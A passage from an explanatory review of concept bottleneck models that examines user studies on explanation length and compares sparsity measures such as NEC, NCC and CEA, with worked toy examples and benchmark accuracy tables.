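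It is also unclear how much of the fall is due to length. The researchers built the longer explanations by relaxing a penalty on the number of concepts, so they included concepts that a shorter explanation could do without, some of which may have been harder to see. The bedroom explanation with 37 concepts, for instance, included "switch" and "spotlight", which are easier to miss than a bed. To separate the two effects, one could ask people about the same eight concepts twice, once on their own and once among 24 others.

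Recall also doesn't account for wrong ticks. Someone who ticked every box would score 100%, even though the extra ticks could make the wrong class rank first. Without a count of wrong ticks, it is hard to know whether people with longer lists became less observant or just more reluctant to tick.

The times might suggest that people rushed through the longer lists. The median time per concept was about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. But some of the time on each photograph, such as the time spent choosing a class, doesn't depend on the length of the list. With more concepts, that fixed time is spread more thinly. The three medians fit a simple formula almost exactly:

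time per image ≈ 8 seconds + 1.2 seconds × number of concepts

This gives 17.6, 27.2 and 46.4 seconds, against the measured 17.4, 27.5 and 46.2. Three medians from separate groups are limited evidence, but they suggest that people worked through the list at a steady pace, with no sign that they began to skim at any point.

### Why accuracy did not fall with recall

People given 32 concepts missed a larger share of them than people given 8, but the correct class had the highest score about as often in both groups. This is possible because a missed concept matters only if it changes which class has the highest score.

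The gull model shows how this can happen. In x3, gull scores 8 and thrush scores 2. A reader who overlooks the webbed feet takes 2 points off the gull score, which is still higher at 6 to 2. In x2, gull scores 4 and thrush scores 3. The webbed feet add only 1 point there, but overlooking them leaves the two classes tied at 3. A long explanation usually contains many concepts with small weights, and people can miss several of those without changing the result.

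The stable accuracy is weak evidence that people can follow a long explanation, because the interface added up the scores for them. Participants had to recognise objects in a photograph, and could have ticked all the boxes correctly without reading the weights. They did not have to weigh the concepts against one another, keep a running total or work out why one class scored higher than another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did make people work with the weights, and found a large difference between two terms and eight.

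Recognising concepts was difficult even with a short list. With 8 concepts, the wrong class ranked first in about 35% of cases. Because of how the researchers chose the photographs, all of these errors came from mismatches between the concepts people ticked and those listed in the dataset's labels. Some of the mismatches may have been errors in the labels. But people who check a concept-based explanation against a picture will face the same difficulty, and cutting the explanation from 32 concepts to 8 would not remove it.

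Checking a CBM's explanation is a slightly different task, because the CBM has already scored the concepts. The reader starts from a claim such as "webbed feet: present" and checks whether it is true. Knowing what to look for might make the feet easier to find, but it might also make people more likely to believe they have seen them.

Participants who saw example images did nearly as well as those who saw concepts, and took less time. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offered little or no advantage for predicting the model's output. The 4.8-point gap between 8 concepts and example images is well within the range of chance for groups of 25. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because example images have no concept scores. Accuracy in that group must therefore be based on the classes people chose, while accuracy in the concept groups is based on the concepts they ticked. Participants'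 own choices might have been more or less accurate than the classes given by the scores.

The same caution applies to comparisons between lengths. The study is not evidence that 8 concepts is the best number, although accuracy was highest there. Accuracy with 8 concepts was 1.6 points higher than with 16 and 1.2 points higher than with 32, while the standard deviations were between 22 and 27. The group with 32 concepts also did slightly better than the group with 16.

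### Where the bound of 32 comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to recognise up to 32 concepts. Between 8 and 32 concepts, time rose steadily, recall fell gradually and accuracy stayed flat, with no sharp break in any of the three. They describe 32 as an upper bound, "beyond which the explanations are much less practically useful", but they have no measurements above 32.

The number is based mainly on what people said they preferred. In the second part of the study, participants compared explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. They saw a bar chart of how often each explanation agreed with the model, then picked the explanation they liked best. 33% chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4.

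These figures could support several bounds. About 94% of people chose 32 concepts or fewer, but about 73% chose 16 or fewer, so someone who wanted a length that most people would accept could reasonably pick 16. The study offered no option between 32 and 64, so it is unknown whether people would have been happy with 40.

The preferences also depend on how correct the bar charts showed the explanations to be at each length. One participant chose 16 concepts because the longer explanations were only a little more correct, and another chose 32 because it was the most correct. If correctness had risen steeply between 16 and 32 concepts, more people would presumably have chosen 32. The answers show how people traded length against correctness for one set of explanations, not how much they could follow. The researchers add that their participants knew little about machine learning, and that developers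 looking for faults in a model might accept longer explanations.

Most participants worked through ten photographs, but the researchers gave the 32-concept group only five, because the full set had made the study "too long and overwhelming". This is a further sign that 32 concepts were a burden, and it suggests that long explanations become tiresome when people have to read several of them. Because the group saw only five photographs, the study could not measure this effect. Going by the median times, the 32-concept group spent just under four minutes on the photographs in total, less than the four and a half minutes of the 16-concept group. The 32-concept group's recall might have been lower if they had done all ten.

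I would therefore treat 32 as a sensible warning against very long lists and not as a measured limit.

### What the experiments imply for a target of five

None of these experiments directly tests the target of about five concepts that many CBM papers use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared two terms with eight, and Ramaswamy and colleagues measured performance only with eight or more. Lage and colleagues included lists of five and ten rules and found no significant effect of length on accuracy, but rules are a different kind of explanation.

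The preferences are slight evidence against a limit of five concepts. About 88% of the participants chose an explanation with eight or more concepts when one with four was available, presumably because the longer explanations agreed with the model more often. This doesn't show that they found eight concepts as easy to follow as four, but it suggests that many people will accept more than five in exchange for closer agreement with the model.

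Researchers still sometimes set such numbers by judgement. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for small sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a model's prediction, or whose removal changes it. Their method can find hundreds or thousands of these sets for a single pattern of behaviour, such as correctly classifying pictures of ships. When measuring how stable the most common sets were, they looked at no more than the top five. They called this a "reasonable upper bound" because hundreds would be impractical for an analyst. That reason seems right, but it would equally justify a limit of ten.

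Their figure of five is also a number of explanations, whereas the five in CBM papers is a number of concepts within one explanation. This matters for diversity because if a model gives a different short explanation for every image, each one may be easy to read, but someone who wants to understand the whole model has to take in many of them. The experiments described here cannot show how well people do that. Lage and colleagues even used a different alien for each question to discourage participants from carrying anything over from one explanation to the next.

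## Counting concepts per class and comparing models at equal counts

To compare the sparsity of two models, researchers have to count concepts the same way for both. Many CBM papers count the non-zero weights in the final layer, which requires neither images nor human readers. Srivastava and colleagues proposed this count, which they called the "number of effective concepts" (NEC), and suggested comparing models only when their counts are equal.

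### Non-zero weights per class

Take a model with C classes and k concepts, and let W_ij be the weight of concept j for class i. Then:

NEC = (1/C) × Σ_i Σ_j 1{W_ij ≠ 0}

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the weight is non-zero and 0 otherwise. The double sum therefore counts the non-zero weights in the whole final layer, and dividing by C gives the average per class.

In the gull and thrush model, gull has non-zero weights on hooked bill, webbed feet and pale breast, and thrush has them on pale breast, spotted belly and long tail. The two classes have six non-zero weights, so NEC is 6 / 2 = 3. Pale breast counts twice because both classes use it, so the model uses five different concepts.

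NEC is the same for every photograph. It is 3 for both x1, where two concepts contribute to the gull score, and x3, where three do. An explanation for a class can contain at most as many concepts as the class has non-zero weights.

A final layer with no zero weights is called dense. Every class then uses every concept, so NEC equals the size of the vocabulary.

### Training a final layer to a target count

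Ordinary training hardly ever sets a weight to exactly zero, so a sparse final layer needs a special training method. The usual one comes from Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), who developed it in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* for networks without named concepts. Their solver, GLM-SAGA, looks for the weights that minimise this quantity:

prediction error + λ × [(1 − α) × ½ × sum of squared weights + α × sum of absolute weights]

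The part in square brackets is the elastic-net penalty. λ sets its strength, and α sets the balance between its two terms. De Santis and colleagues use α = 0.99, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the absolute weights. In the gull and thrush model, the absolute weights add up to 8 and the squared weights to 12, so the penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.01 × 12/2 + 0.99 × 8 = 7.98.

The absolute term sets some weights to exactly zero. It adds the same penalty per unit of weight however small the weight is, so a weight stays at zero unless moving it would reduce the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty. The squared term adds less penalty per unit as a weight approaches zero, so it shrinks weights without removing them. It is mainly useful for concepts that nearly always occur together. Weights of 1 and 1 have the same absolute sum as weights of 2 and 0 but a smaller sum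 of squares, so the squared term favours splitting the weight between the two concepts.

With a large enough λ, every weight is zero. As λ falls, more weights become non-zero, until the layer is dense. The solver computes a series of solutions along the way, called the regularization path. After each step, it also sets any weight below a small threshold to zero. Norrenbrock and colleagues explain that this ensures the sparsity is real.

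Srivastava and colleagues compute 50 solutions, with values of λ evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from a maximum down to 1/500 of it. They keep the solution whose NEC is closest to the target, then delete the smallest weights until the NEC is exact. For the 200 species in CUB, a target NEC of 5 means 1,000 non-zero weights, so they would delete 30 weights if the closest solution had 1,030.

Deleting a few weights should do little harm, but the smallest weights are not always the least important. Bringing the gull and thrush model down to an NEC of 2 means deleting two of its four weights of size 1. Deleting gull's weight on webbed feet and thrush's weight on long tail leaves the two classes tied at 3 in x2, whereas deleting both weights on pale breast leaves gull ahead, 1 to 0. The choice of weights can therefore affect the result, so it is worth checking how much of a model's sparsity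 comes from training and how much from deleting weights afterwards.

The only way to reduce NEC in a model with a dense final layer is to shrink its concept vocabulary. LM4CV, the earlier method, deliberately uses a small concept set, so at NEC=5 all its classes share five concepts. Srivastava and colleagues print its explanations for three different birds at this setting, and all three contain the same five, including "Broad tail that is shorter than other pelican species".

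### Why the counts should be equal

Accuracy usually rises with NEC, because the model can use more information for each class. Some of the rise may be unrelated to what the concepts mean, since a model can reach high accuracy even with random concepts if it can use enough of them. A model at NEC=30 could easily appear to have better concepts than a rival at NEC=5 only because it uses more of them.

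To avoid this, Srivastava and colleagues report two figures. Accuracy at NEC=5 (ANEC-5) is the accuracy of a model whose final layer averages five non-zero weights per class. They chose five so that users could inspect every concept behind a decision without much effort. Average accuracy (ANEC-avg) is the mean accuracy at NEC levels of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

Equal counts don't guarantee short explanations. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports NEC values between about 25 and 34 for several methods with the same ResNet50 backbone on five datasets. The comparison is reasonably even, but the explanations could be five or six times as long as the usual target.

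Accuracy also depends on the backbone. On ImageNet at NEC=5, Srivastava and colleagues' VLG-CBM reached 59.74% with one backbone and 73.15% with another. Because its baselines all have different backbones, *AnyBottle* (2026) reports how far each model falls short of the network it learned from instead of comparing absolute accuracies.

### The VLG-CBM results

Srivastava and colleagues tested VLG-CBM on five benchmarks: CUB, ImageNet, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and Places365 (scenes in 365 classes). They compared it with LM4CV, LF-CBM (the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues) and LaBo, which has a language model write concepts for each class. LaBo has a dense final layer and no way to control NEC, so they trained a sparse layer on its concept scores. "Random" is a concept layer with random, untrained weights.

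The first table covers models built on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. Each cell shows ANEC-5 followed by ANEC-avg, in percent.

| Dataset | Random | LF-CBM | LM4CV | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 67.55 / 77.45 | 84.05 / 85.43 | 53.72 / 69.02 | 78.69 / 82.05 | 88.55 / 88.63 |
| CIFAR100 | 29.52 / 47.21 | 56.52 / 62.24 | 14.64 / 36.70 | 44.82 / 55.18 | 65.73 / 66.48 |
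| ImageNet | 18.04 / 39.63 | 52.88 / 62.24 | 3.77 / 26.65 | 24.27 / 45.53 | 59.74 / 62.70 |
| CUB | 25.37 / 40.13 | 31.35 / 52.70 | 3.63 / 15.25 | 41.97 / 59.27 | 60.38 / 66.03 |

The second table covers ordinary image classifiers as backbones, which LM4CV and LaBo do not support.

| Dataset | Random | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 68.91 / 73.44 | 53.51 / 69.11 | 75.79 / 75.82 |
| Places365 | 17.57 / 28.62 | 37.65 / 42.10 | 41.92 / 42.55 |
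| ImageNet | 41.49 / 61.97 | 60.30 / 67.92 | 73.15 / 73.98 |

VLG-CBM has the highest values in every row. Its smallest lead at NEC=5 is 4.27 points, over LF-CBM on Places365. The paper's abstract also gives a largest lead of 51.09 points, over LM4CV on CIFAR100. The lead over LM4CV on CUB is larger, at 56.75 points. Both gaps mean little, because LM4CV had to separate 100 classes on CIFAR100 and 200 on CUB with only five concepts.

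The CUB row of the first table shows how comparing models at unequal concept counts could mislead. At equal counts, LaBo is more accurate than LF-CBM, by more than 10 points at NEC=5 and by nearly 6 on average over the five higher levels. ANEC-5 makes up one sixth of ANEC-avg, so a model's average over the higher levels is (6 × ANEC-avg − ANEC-5) / 5. For LF-CBM this is about 57%, which would look 15 points better than LaBo if compared with LaBo's 41.97% at NEC=5.

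By the same calculation, LF-CBM averages slightly more than VLG-CBM from NEC=10 to NEC=30 on Places365 (43.0% against 42.7%) and with CLIP on ImageNet (64.1% against 63.3%). VLG-CBM's higher overall average in these two cases therefore comes entirely from its advantage at NEC=5. The ImageNet comparison is less certain because LF-CBM's ANEC-avg is given as 62.24% on both CIFAR100 and ImageNet, which could be a copying error. Srivastava and colleagues did not repeat the experiments to estimate error bars because of the computation required, so differences of less than a point could be noise.

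In at least one case, accuracy at NEC=5 is also a poor test of what the concepts mean. With the ordinary backbone on CUB, the random layer scored 68.91%, 15 points more than LF-CBM. That backbone had already learned to classify the birds in CUB, which may be why a few random combinations of its features were so informative. VLG-CBM's accuracy on this dataset hardly changes with NEC, but this may not mean that five concepts per class are enough. De Santis and colleagues attribute the model's high accuracy to information leakage, because it learned each concept only from images of the classes to which that concept had been assigned.

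### A single score for accuracy and number of concepts

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that NEC requires changes during training and tuning of settings. That is true of accuracy at a fixed NEC, although anyone can count the non-zero weights of a finished model. They propose a score that needs no retraining, concept-efficient accuracy (CEA):

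CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^β, where k = ⌈log₂ l⌉

Here l is the number of classes, m is the number of concepts, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The exponent β sets how heavily the score penalises extra concepts, and Zhao and colleagues use 0.25. The base k is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to tell l classes apart. It is 10 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and 3 for HAM10000, a dataset with seven classes of skin lesion.

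DN-CBM, for example, takes its 8,192 concepts from CLIP's internal features. On ImageNet, the base-10 logarithm of 8,192 is 3.91, and raising that to the power 0.25 gives 1.406. Dividing the model's accuracy of 73.1% by 1.406 gives a CEA of 52.0%. The base is smaller when there are fewer classes, so the same number of concepts lowers the score more. On HAM10000 the base is 3, which raises the divisor to 1.692 and reduces an accuracy of 80.5% to a CEA of 47.6%.

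Zhao and colleagues compared nine models on 11 datasets. These are the averages for five of the models. The five include PS-CBM, their own model, which merges similar concepts and shares them only among relevant classes. They also include Res-CBM, which adds concepts to its vocabulary step by step.

| Method | CEA | Number of concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS-CBM | 59.0% | 545 | 78.3% |
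| VLG-CBM | 57.0% | 732 | 75.2% |
| Res-CBM | 56.7% | 291 | 71.8% |
| LM4CV | 56.4% | 873 | 73.4% |
| DN-CBM | 53.4% | 8,192 | 77.3% |

Res-CBM and LM4CV have almost the same CEA, although LM4CV is 1.6 points more accurate and has three times as many concepts. You can't tell from CEA alone which model to choose when accuracy matters most.

The ranking also depends on β. With β at 0, CEA equals accuracy, and DN-CBM moves from last place in the table to second. Going by the averages, Res-CBM would overtake PS-CBM if β were above about 0.83. Zhao and colleagues describe β as shifting the emphasis between accuracy and compactness, so the choice of 0.25 reflects a preference about that trade-off.

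A more basic problem is that m is the size of the vocabulary. At equal accuracy, a model with 545 concepts gets the same CEA whether each class uses five of them or all 545. CEA therefore doesn't measure sparsity, and a model that scores well could still give very long explanations.

The formula also fails for models with two classes, because k is then 1 and logarithms to base 1 do not exist. The gull and thrush model therefore has no CEA. The justification for k is doubtful too, because it assumes that each concept gives only a yes or a no. PS-CBM's final layer receives scores that can take many values, and one such score can separate more than two classes.

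### What a count of weights can hide

NEC counts a weight of 0.001 the same as a weight of 2. If gull had a weight of 0.001 on spotted belly, NEC would rise from 3 to 3.5, but even a score of 2 for that concept would add only 0.002 to the gull score. The count also depends on the threshold below which the training software sets weights to zero. For clarity, De Santis and colleagues left weights of 0.1 or less out of their class-weight diagrams, but NEC still counts them.

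In one of VLG-CBM's explanations, for a photograph of a bobolink (a North American songbird), "black v on the back" contributes 4.30 and "black and white striped head" contributes 1.94. The next three concepts contribute 0.27, 0.07 and 0.01, and all the others together contribute 0.03. The first two concepts account for 94% of the total, so a reader could ignore the rest. But NEC counts every concept with a non-zero weight for the class, which here includes the five listed and at least one of the others, so the count is at least six.

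As the bobolink example suggests, a class can have more concepts than the average. Srivastava and colleagues plotted the number of concepts per class for their CUB and Places365 models at NEC=5 and found that most classes used close to five and a few used more. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes accuracy at a given NEC as performance under a "strict budget" of active concepts, but NEC limits only the average across classes.

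The average also counts rare and common classes equally. Suppose a model has three classes with 11, 2 and 2 non-zero weights, so its NEC is 5. If 80% of the images belong to the first class, the number of non-zero weights per class, averaged over images, is 9.2. This could well happen in practice. In the skin-lesion model of De Santis and colleagues, melanocytic nevus (an ordinary mole) had a richer set of concepts than the much rarer dermatofibroma, which they think may be due to the difference in class size.

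De Santis and colleagues object instead that a fixed NEC limits how many different concepts a model can use. That number cannot exceed the number of non-zero weights, which is NEC multiplied by the number of classes. With three classes, NEC=5 allows at most 15 concepts. A model that separates two classes with a single output can use only five.

This is a problem when members of the same class look different. Suppose gull is one of a model's three classes, and the model needs three concepts to recognise gulls in flight, three others for gulls on the water and another three for gulls on the nest. Each explanation would contain only three concepts, but the gull class would need nine non-zero weights. At NEC=5, that would leave six for the other two classes together. De Santis and colleagues therefore proposed the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which counts the concepts that matter in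 each decision and does not limit the vocabulary in this way.

When there are many classes, a limit on NEC may not restrict how many concepts a model can use. NEC=5 allows 1,000 concepts on CUB and 5,000 on ImageNet, but the models of De Santis and colleagues had only 278 and 2,648 available. Their skin-lesion model had 73 concepts for seven classes, so NEC=5 limited it to 35. It used 29 and was 69.4% accurate. At NCC=5 it used 47 and was 72.8% accurate. This gain of 3.4 points was larger than the gains on CUB and ImageNet, which were about 1 point each.

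The larger gain fits their argument but is not strong evidence for it. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, rose by only 1.2 points on the skin lesions, about the same as the gain in accuracy on CUB. NCC=5 is also a looser requirement than NEC=5 on all three datasets, so some of the gain probably does not come from the limit on the vocabulary.

### What to report

A paper that uses NEC should report the accuracy at every level it tested, because a single level or an average can hide the point where one model overtakes another. A full curve also shows how many concepts each model needs to reach the same accuracy. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, for example, the new model needs 20 concepts to match the accuracy a CLIP baseline reaches with about 70. *AnyBottle* reports a similar curve, but its horizontal axis is the total number of concepts available to the model,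 so its accuracies can't be compared with those at a given NEC. The accuracy of an ordinary classifier on the same backbone is a useful reference line. On CUB, it was 76.70%, compared with 75.79% for VLG-CBM at NEC=5.

Papers should report the distribution of concepts per class as well as the average. A histogram is best, but the median, the maximum and the share of classes above the target would reveal most problems. If some classes are much more common than others, an average weighted by the number of images in each class is also worth reporting.

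Finally, a paper should state how many concepts the vocabulary contains and how many of them the model uses, meaning those with a non-zero weight for at least one class. At NEC=5, the CUB model of De Santis and colleagues used 253 of its 278 concepts. It had 1,000 non-zero weights, so each of those concepts was used for about four species on average. The skin-lesion model had 35 non-zero weights across 29 concepts, so most of those concepts were used for only one class.

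## Counting concepts in a single decision

A model can use few concepts for each class and still use most of its vocabulary on every image. At NEC=5 (an average of five non-zero weights per class), ImageNet's 1,000 classes have 5,000 non-zero weights in total, which can be spread over thousands of different concepts. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) measured how many concepts affect one decision, counting a concept as active for an image if its score was not zero and it had a non-zero weight for at least one class.

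VLG-CBM at NEC=5 had about 3,019 active concepts per ImageNet photograph, or 70% of its vocabulary. LF-CBM had 4,238, or 94%. On CUB, both models used more than 98% of their concepts. The counts are high because concept scores are rarely exactly zero. Even a photograph of a gull would have some small score for "indicator lights", which would be included in the total for "modem".

The count describes the whole calculation, but it overstates what a reader has to follow. Someone who wants to know why the model predicted gull rather than thrush needs only the concepts with weights for those two classes, about ten at NEC=5. Most of the 3,019 active concepts affect only classes that scored well below the top.

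### Selecting concepts for each image

Schrodi and his co-authors prefer a model that leaves most of its concepts unused on any one image, so they set most of the concept scores to zero before the final layer. Their model finds concepts as directions in the backbone's feature space, and scores each one by the cosine similarity between its direction and the image's features. A selector subtracts a learned offset from each score, keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. A sparse linear layer then computes the class scores from the remaining values, so each prediction is still a weighted sum.

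They also tried two selectors that can keep a different number of concepts for each image. Both set a score to zero if it is below the concept's offset. One then subtracts the offset from the remaining scores, and the other leaves them unchanged. The results were similar, but the top-k selector is easier to control because the number of active concepts depends only on k.

Each cell below gives the share of the vocabulary that was active per image, followed by accuracy, both in percent. The black box is the ordinary classifier that supplied the backbone.

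| Model | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | – / 80.9 | – / 76.7 | – / 53.69 |
| LF-CBM | 93.74 / 78.09 | 99.95 / 74.38 | 90.64 / 50.67 |
| VLG-CBM | 70.21 / 78.78 | 98.66 / 75.44 | 63.27 / 51.67 |
| Discovered concepts, no selection | 100 / 79.80 | 100 / 75.15 | 100 / 52.41 |
| Discovered concepts, top-k selection | 1.4 / 79.32 | 32.1 / 74.96 | 8.88 / 51.20 |

On ImageNet, selection reduced the number of active concepts from 3,000 to 42 and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on CUB and by 1.2 on Places365, where VLG-CBM was slightly more accurate than the model with selection.

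Forty-two concepts would still be too many to read, but the final layer is sparse, so many of them probably have no weight for the predicted class. The selector also ranks concepts by score before the weights are applied, so it can drop a concept that determines the prediction. In image x2 of the gull and thrush model, pale breast scores 3 and webbed feet scores 1. Keeping only the highest-scoring concept would leave the two classes tied at 3.

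In a user study by Schrodi and colleagues, people strongly preferred the top-k model's explanations to LF-CBM's. The two models also use different concepts, so the preference may have little to do with length.

### The number of contributing concepts

A count of active concepts has the same weakness as NEC, since a contribution of 0.001 counts as much as a contribution of 4. The number of contributing concepts (NCC), which De Santis and colleagues proposed, leaves out contributions that are too small to matter. For one image and one class, the calculation has three steps:

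1. Multiply each concept's score by its weight for the class, and drop any minus sign.
2. Sort the results from largest to smallest.
3. Add them up in that order until the sum reaches a set share τ of the total. The count is the number of concepts added.

NCC is the average of these counts. Write u₍₁₎ for the largest absolute contribution, u₍₂₎ for the next, and so on. With N images, C classes and K concepts:

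NCC_τ = (1 / (N × C)) × Σ_i Σ_r κ(i, r)

κ(i, r) = the smallest m for which u₍₁₎ + … + u₍m₎ ≥ τ × (u₍₁₎ + … + u₍K₎)

Here i is the image and r is the class. NCC=5 at τ=0.95 means that, on average, five concepts are enough to cover at least 95% of the total absolute contribution to a class score. The total excludes the constant that the final layer adds for each class.

For the predicted class in the gull and thrush model, which is always gull, the counts are:

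| Image | Absolute contributions, largest first | Running share of the total | Count at τ=0.95 | Count at τ=0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4, 1 | 80%, 100% | 2 | 1 |
| x2 | 3, 1 | 75%, 100% | 2 | 2 |
| x3 | 4, 2, 2 | 50%, 75%, 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | | | 2.33 | 2 |

NEC is 3 for gull in every photograph. NCC is lower for x1 than for x3, which matches what a reader would see in the two explanations.

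### How τ, averaging and centring change the count

Lowering τ from 0.95 to 0.8 halves the count for x1 but leaves the counts for the other two images unchanged. The effect depends on how the contributions are spread, so there is no general way to convert a count at one coverage level to a count at another. In a real example, the VLG-CBM explanation for the bobolink photograph from the previous section, the two largest contributions cover 94% of the total, so the count is 2 at τ=0.9 and 3 at τ=0.95.

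De Santis and colleagues prove that NCC equals NEC at τ=1, provided that no concept with a non-zero weight ever has a score of zero. A class with m non-zero weights then has m non-zero contributions in every image, and all m are needed to reach the full total. The gull and thrush model doesn't meet this condition, because many of its scores are zero.

The formula averages over all classes, including the ones the model did not choose. In the example, the total contribution to thrush in x1 is zero, so the count is 0. In x2 and x3 only pale breast contributes to thrush, so the count is 1. The six counts at τ=0.95 are 2, 2 and 3 for gull and 0, 1 and 1 for thrush. Their mean is 1.5, well below the mean of 2.33 for the predicted class alone, for the same model and images.

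With many classes, the average barely reflects the explanations that people read. Suppose a model with 1,000 classes needs 20 concepts to explain the class it predicts and five for each of the others. Its NCC is (20 + 999 × 5) / 1,000 = 5.015. De Santis and his co-authors mention that one can compute NCC for the predicted class alone. That version better reflects what a reader will see.

The third choice is where to put zero on the scale of concept scores. Sparse-layer training usually standardises the scores by subtracting each concept's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a finished model, subtracting the mean changes the contributions, but the division doesn't, because multiplying the concept's weight by the standard deviation cancels it out.

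In the example, the means over the three images are 4/3 for hooked bill, 4/3 for webbed feet and 5/3 for pale breast. Image x1 then looks like this:

| Concept | Original score | Original contribution to gull | Centred score | Centred contribution to gull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hooked bill | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| webbed feet | 1 | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| pale breast | 0 | 0 | −1.67 | −1.67 |

The model makes the same predictions as before if its constant rises from 0 to 5.67 for gull and from 0 to 1.67 for thrush. The gull score is still 5, but the explanation is very different. Pale breast, which is absent from x1 and used to contribute nothing, now has the largest absolute contribution. The two largest contributions cover only 90% of the total, so the count at τ=0.95 rises from 2 to 3.

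Centring the other two images raises the count for x2 from 2 to 3 and leaves the count for x3 at 3, so the mean count for the predicted class rises from 2.33 to 3. The counts also depend on which images are used to compute the means for centring. If the training set contained many more thrushes, for example, the average score for webbed feet would probably be lower, and the feet in x1 might count in favour of gull.

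An NCC of 5 could therefore describe very different explanations. A paper that reports an NCC should also state τ, which classes the average covers and how the scores were centred. De Santis and colleagues treat the scores as centred in their proof for τ=1, so their counts include concepts that matter because they are less evident than usual.

### Accuracy at five contributing concepts

De Santis and his co-authors tested their own model, M-CBM, and three others, adjusting the sparsity penalty to reach NCC=5 with τ=0.95. They also report balanced accuracy for ISIC2018, a set of skin-lesion images, because its seven classes differ greatly in size.

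| Model | CUB | ISIC2018 | ISIC2018, balanced | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 76.67% | 79.37% | 75.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 70.14% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.12% | 64.55% | 64.63% | – |
| LF-CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 64.29% | 62.20% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 42.47% | 60.23% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.21% | 35.38% | 39.85% | 46.71% |

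The modified VLG-CBM looks for each concept in every training image, not just in images from the classes assigned to that concept. This would have taken about 300 GPU-days on ImageNet, so that cell of the table is empty.

M-CBM comes closest to the black box on all three datasets. It falls short by 3.0 points on CUB, 4.0 on ImageNet and 6.6 on ISIC2018 (5.2 in balanced accuracy). DN-CBM can't be fairly compared with the black box because it has a CLIP backbone.

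Much of M-CBM's lead depends on the strict limit. On CUB, it leads LF-CBM by 15.6 points at NCC=5. The paper also reports average accuracies over NCC levels of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, which imply an average lead of only about 0.6 points over the five higher levels. Someone willing to read ten or more concepts would therefore have little reason, on accuracy alone, to prefer M-CBM for classifying birds.

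The M-CBM figures are averages of three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.21 points or less. All three runs used the same concept labels, so the spread doesn't include variation from the labelling, which could be large. The labels came from the language model GPT-4.1. When De Santis and colleagues instead used an open-source model, InternVL3.5, to name and label the concepts, accuracy at NCC=5 fell to 71.40% on CUB, 67.33% on ISIC2018 and 56.76% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is below LF-CBM's. InternVL3.5 tended to give concepts vague and similar names, so more of them were merged and the ImageNet vocabulary shrank from 2,648 concepts to 1,768.

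### Counting towards the class score

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) introduced DN-CBM and measured its sparsity by counting how many concepts it takes to reach 0.9 of the class score (the logit). This looks almost the same as NCC, but the class score is a signed total, in which contributions for and against the class partly cancel.

Suppose three concepts contribute 5, 4 and −4 to a class. If we count from the largest contribution, the first concept alone reaches the class score of 5, so the count is 1. NCC's count is 3, because the absolute contributions add up to 13 and it takes all three concepts to reach 95% of that. A count based on the class score makes models with conflicting evidence look sparser, because negative contributions lower the target. If no contribution is negative, the count based on the class score is the same as NCC at τ=0.9.

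The constant can also distort this count. In the centred version of x1, the constant for gull is 5.67 and the class score is 5, so the constant exceeds 0.9 of the score before any concept is added. DN-CBM avoids this problem because its final layer has no constants.

Rao and colleagues report that explanations can use very few concepts with only a small loss of accuracy. This seems to conflict with the table above. Their DN-CBM with the ViT-B/16 backbone reached 79.5% on ImageNet with no limit on the number of concepts, but De Santis and colleagues measured only 60.23% at NCC=5. The two findings could both be correct, because Rao and colleagues used a lower coverage level and a target that cancellation can reduce, and they also varied how they extracted the concepts. Their result is therefore not evidence that DN-CBM does well at NCC=5.

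### Thresholds, the Gini index and entropy

Many other measures exist. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. They found no consensus on which metrics to use.

One simple measure is the number of contributions above a fixed threshold. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, applied it to explanations that score each word of a sentence for its importance to a language model's decision. A fixed threshold is a problem because the size of the contributions is partly arbitrary. Multiplying all the weights and constants of a linear layer by ten changes neither the predicted classes nor NCC, but it can push many more contributions over the threshold.

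A threshold also favors models whose contributions are all small. For one image of a melanoma, DN-CBM's explanation was "magnesium" at 0.05 and "ted" at 0.03, with all other concepts summing to 0.0. A threshold of 0.1 would give this explanation a count of zero. NCC would give it a count of about 2, which is low enough to look good even though neither word is related to melanoma.

Dhaini and his co-authors also used the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is close to 1 when a few contributions make up nearly all of the total and 0 when all contributions are equal. With the absolute contributions sorted from smallest (c₁) to largest (c_K), the usual formula is:

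Gini = Σ_j (2j − K − 1) × c_j / (K × Σ_j c_j)

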